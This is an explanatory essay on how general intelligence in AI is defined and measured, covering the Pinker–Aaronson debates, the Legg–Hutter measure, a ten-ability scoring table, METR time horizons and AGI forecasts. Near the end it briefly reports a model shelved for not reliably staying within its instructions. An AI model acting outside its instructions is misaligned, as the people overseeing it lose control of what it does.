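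Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many other fields, including world politics. He also thought speed would help less than Aaronson supposed. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit doubles the number, a blind search running a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten experiments. If a project is half thinking and half laboratory work, speeding up the thinking a thousandfold makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

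The point about experiments is good, but the point about search is weaker because, as Aaronson replied in the comments, the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a better objection. A mediocre physicist of 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would probably write thousands of mediocre papers, so speed can't be what made Einstein exceptional. Davis also doubted that Austen's gift had anything in common with the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's.

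Aaronson was much clearer than Pinker about what evidence would count. He expected to know far more by 2030, after seeing whether larger models came to represent the world and themselves, rejected absurd premises, avoided contradicting themselves, and produced original proofs and scientific hypotheses. Four years later, models have produced original proofs. In the comments he had imagined an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, and in November 2026 a mathematician announced a proof for which Claude had supplied key steps. The evidence on the other items is more mixed.

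Aaronson had changed his mind before. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes a comment in which he says he once thought the claim that enough computing power would bring human-level AI was one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard. He now thought it "contained more rightness than almost anyone imagined back in 2000", though new ideas such as the transformer had helped.

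New Savanna's blogger was just as surprised by GPT-3 but drew a different lesson. Suppose AI is a string of 10,000 Christmas lights, wired so that none lights up until every bulb works. Researchers know how many bulbs they have replaced but not how many of the others are broken. The analogy is too pessimistic in one way, because AI systems are useful long before they are complete. But it explains why researchers can make impressive progress without knowing how much work is left.

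### IQ, Superman and the general-purpose computer

The writer Sarah Constantin prompted the second exchange by noting that Pinker defends the use of IQ tests and of g, the "general factor" behind them, and asking why a machine shouldn't have much more g than any person. Aaronson published Pinker's answer that July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

People who do well on one part of an IQ test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as remembering strings of digits. The general factor is the single score that best captures what the parts have in common. Pinker compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers also tend to be better at fencing and shooting, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody can build a superathlete by extending the scale. By the 1970s, simple programs could beat people at several parts of an IQ test, but this didn't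 help computers drive cars. He thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3.

Pinker is right that abilities that correlate in people needn't correlate in machines. A pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Language models' abilities, however, do correlate. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in their scores on common benchmarks. As with people, this doesn't explain how the models work, and it may largely reflect that some had much more training than others. But it makes it reasonable to say that one language model is more capable overall than another.

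Aaronson also noted in the comments that language models had learned basic arithmetic, then word problems with several steps, but had not yet mastered elite math competitions. He asked why they would improve in the same order as people unless they were gaining more of something like mathematical ability. The models later mastered the competitions, as he expected. But harder problems contain easier ones, so almost any learner would follow roughly this order.

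Pinker then compared superintelligence to the powers of Superman. Everyone can imagine and would recognise them, but no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and great strength. People get such powers one at a time, from aeroplanes and X-ray machines. Aaronson thought this was a retreat, because Pinker now seemed to accept that the idea of superintelligence made sense and to deny only that anyone could build it. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who heard about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult sums, and asked why one machine should do all of these. The analogy is strong because a general-purpose computer does combine many abilities in one machine, but it doesn't show that intelligence will work the same way.

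Pinker's best counterexample was driving. It seems simple, and automating it promises huge profits, yet in 2022 he thought surpassing human drivers was still years if not decades away. Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025, so "decades" was too pessimistic. But Waymo achieved this through years of engineering directed at driving, as Pinker would have predicted.

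Pinker and Aaronson never agreed. Pinker ended by asking why anyone would pay to duplicate a whole human being when even one good tool is hard to build. Aaronson asked whether Pinker thought machines that do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or might arrive this century but still be mere tools. By then they were arguing mostly about what engineers could build, a question evidence can settle, and much less about whether the term "general intelligence" meant anything.

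### Removing the restrictions of Go

In 2020, Russell avoided having to define general intelligence by starting from Go and removing the game's simplifications one at a time while keeping the same quality of decision. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he complained that most definitions of generality amount to saying that humans are general because they can do what humans do. He still saw some merit in the idea, because most people could learn to be a doctor, a carpenter or an advertising salesperson, at least to a reasonable standard.

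Researchers have since removed several of the restrictions he listed, though mostly in separate systems:

- **Everything is visible.** Programs had beaten professionals at poker, where players hide their cards, by 2019. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 at Stratego, where players can't see which of their opponent's pieces is which.
- **The rules are known.** DeepMind's MuZero learned Go, chess and Atari games without being told how they worked. The best models of late 2026 can do something similar in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, with far less practice on each game.
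- **There are only a few hundred options.** A language model typically chooses among 100,000 or more tokens at every step, and may write tens of thousands of them before it answers.
- **The game is short.** Russell had in mind plans that take years. No system has shown that it can carry one out alone.

Unlike any game program, language models are free of most of these restrictions at once. But they don't make decisions as well as Russell asked for. KataGo is far better than professionals at Go, apart from its blind spots, and no language model is that far ahead of good managers at running a company. Russell's approach doesn't need a single scale, but it does need some way to judge decisions in the real world, where there is no score.

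### What different definitions count

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formal measure of general intelligence in 2007, though Pinker later told Aaronson that no logician had ever described what general intelligence would be. The measure adds up the average total reward that a system would earn in each environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment is weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

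The weights are essential because if every conceivable environment counted equally, no learning method would be better than guessing, just as nobody could learn an animal concept while treating all 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities as equally likely. Another reader of Aaronson's blog used this result to argue that intelligence only makes sense for a particular problem. Aaronson answered that nobody cares how a system would do in a completely random environment, because the real world has a lot of structure to exploit.

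Legg and Hutter's measure is a single scale with a best possible system at the top. Both men helped write the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, which places human-level AI and superintelligence along that scale and stresses that a system far beyond human level would still not be omnipotent. This is a good answer to Pinker's complaint that the idea is mystical. But nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The weights given to environments also depend on the programming language used to describe them, the same weakness that made copying a number "simpler" than rounding it.

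OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the comments under the first exchange, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a more modest definition, a system that could be an above-average worker in 80 per cent of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely.

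Results on this kind of standard depend heavily on what counts as a piece of work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, which gave models well-defined assignments from 44 occupations. Expert graders rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of cases. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tested systems on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Both figures describe systems of the same period, but they are more than a year old and the current ones are probably higher.

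### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare machines with one person instead of the whole economy. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. Bengio and Marcus, who had debated hybrid systems in 2019, both signed the paper. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of human test results, and gives each a maximum of 10 points:

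| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's lowest score was for storing memories. The tests for this include recalling the gist of a story and following a user's preferences over time without a reminder. Its next lowest score was for speed, followed by working memory, vision and retrieval, which includes not making things up.

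The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, a rate that would bring it to 100 in early 2029. But none of the gain came from storing memories, and reading and mathematics are already at their maximum scores, so the total could easily stall at around 90.

The published table stops at GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the table's figures. Judging by their ARC-AGI results, the models of late 2026 would almost certainly do better at reasoning. It is harder to say whether they would get any points for long-term storage. Many can save notes and search them later, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability, not workarounds for its absence.

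The single total also depends on how the abilities are combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the human theory specifies which abilities to include but not how to weight or combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues use a simple sum. If they had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, a common way to penalise imbalance, GPT-5 would have scored zero, because one of its scores is zero.

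The list leaves out physical skill. The human theory has sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but makes physical and sensory skill half of its score for generality. A system with no such skill that was perfect at everything else would score 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but 50 per cent on this one. Current models have some physical skill, since they can control robots, but far less than people.

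Pinker's objection to IQ applies here too. Psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree would never show up in such data, even though a machine might lack it.

### Uneven ability

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why tests designed for humans can mislead when given to language models. A person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can also do primary-school sums, so passing a test of the first is good evidence of the second. A language model may succeed at the harder task and fail at the easier one, or answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. Bar exams were also written for people, who haven't memorised a large part of the internet.

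Mitchell finds several faults in the tests that developers use. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Most tests also count only right answers, and a system can be right for the wrong reason. One network seemed good at recognising malignant skin lesions, but it was partly relying on the rulers that doctors often place next to them in photographs.

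Much of this evidence comes from old systems, and the leading models of 2026 make fewer of these mistakes. The evidence is also compatible with the single factor that Ruan's team found, because a model that is better than another overall will usually be better at most things, even if its strengths and weaknesses are very unlike a person's. But the evidence means that a high score in one area is a poor guide to performance in another, and people assume otherwise when they call a system generally intelligent.

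Mitchell also describes the view that language models are more like libraries or markets than like individuals, because they give people access to what a whole society has written. This comparison is useful for understanding chatbots, but less so for understanding a system that works alone for hours. Two of AI's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, wanted to call the field "complex information processing". If that name had been adopted, fewer people might have asked how intelligent a program was.

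### How long a task a model can finish

The research organisation METR measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, roughly as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b measures how steeply the curve falls. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is called its 50 per cent time horizon.

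METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Recent estimates suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around the spring of 2027, but METR would need new tasks to check this.

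Most jobs require a success rate well above 50 per cent. In its original report on GPT-5, METR gave a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and about 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. If the same curve held further out, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't have enough data to confirm the 99 per cent estimate, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks when an employer can't tolerate mistakes.

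The tasks are also tidier than most work, including research, because a program must be able to score them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and other colleagues of Sayash Kapoor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The model did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human help.

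Office work shows a similar gap between doing tasks and finishing projects. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. This may be partly because people still have to review the code and decide what to build. A model must also stay within its instructions, which none of the ten abilities in the 2025 definition covers. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests.

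### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts

These differences became a public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The newspaper Expansión ran an article titled *AGI has arrived*, which also reported that Marcus disputed the claim. ARC Prize was right not to call Astra AGI, because its test covers only one part of intelligence.

The case for calling Astra generally intelligent is fairly good under the definition in Genewein and colleagues' report, which requires only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The case is weaker under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be autonomous and to do most economically valuable work, including manual work. The definition Marcus signed in 2025 also gives him good grounds for denying that Astra qualifies, because it requires a full score on long-term memory.

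### How the definition moves the date

Forecasts of general intelligence differ by decades, and the forecasters are often predicting different things. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions. One is when a "weakly general" system will pass four tests, including school mathematics and an old Atari game. The other is when a system will also be able to assemble a complicated model car and pass a long, adversarial Turing test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about machines that could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

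| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" system | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General system, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beats 90 per cent of professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
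| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its superforecasters gave 2047. Because the standard includes the word "every", a system that outperformed 90 per cent of lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it was a mediocre film editor. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

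Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differences among the forecasters rather than in their definitions of AGI. Metaculus users tend to follow AI closely, and the researchers in the 2023 survey answered before reasoning models existed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he complained that people now quietly leave physical work out of the definition.

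The 2023 survey separates the two causes best because researchers were assigned questions at random. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' forecasts for the two milestones were 69 years apart. Randomly assigned groups can't have had such different views of the technology, so most of the gap must come from the wording.
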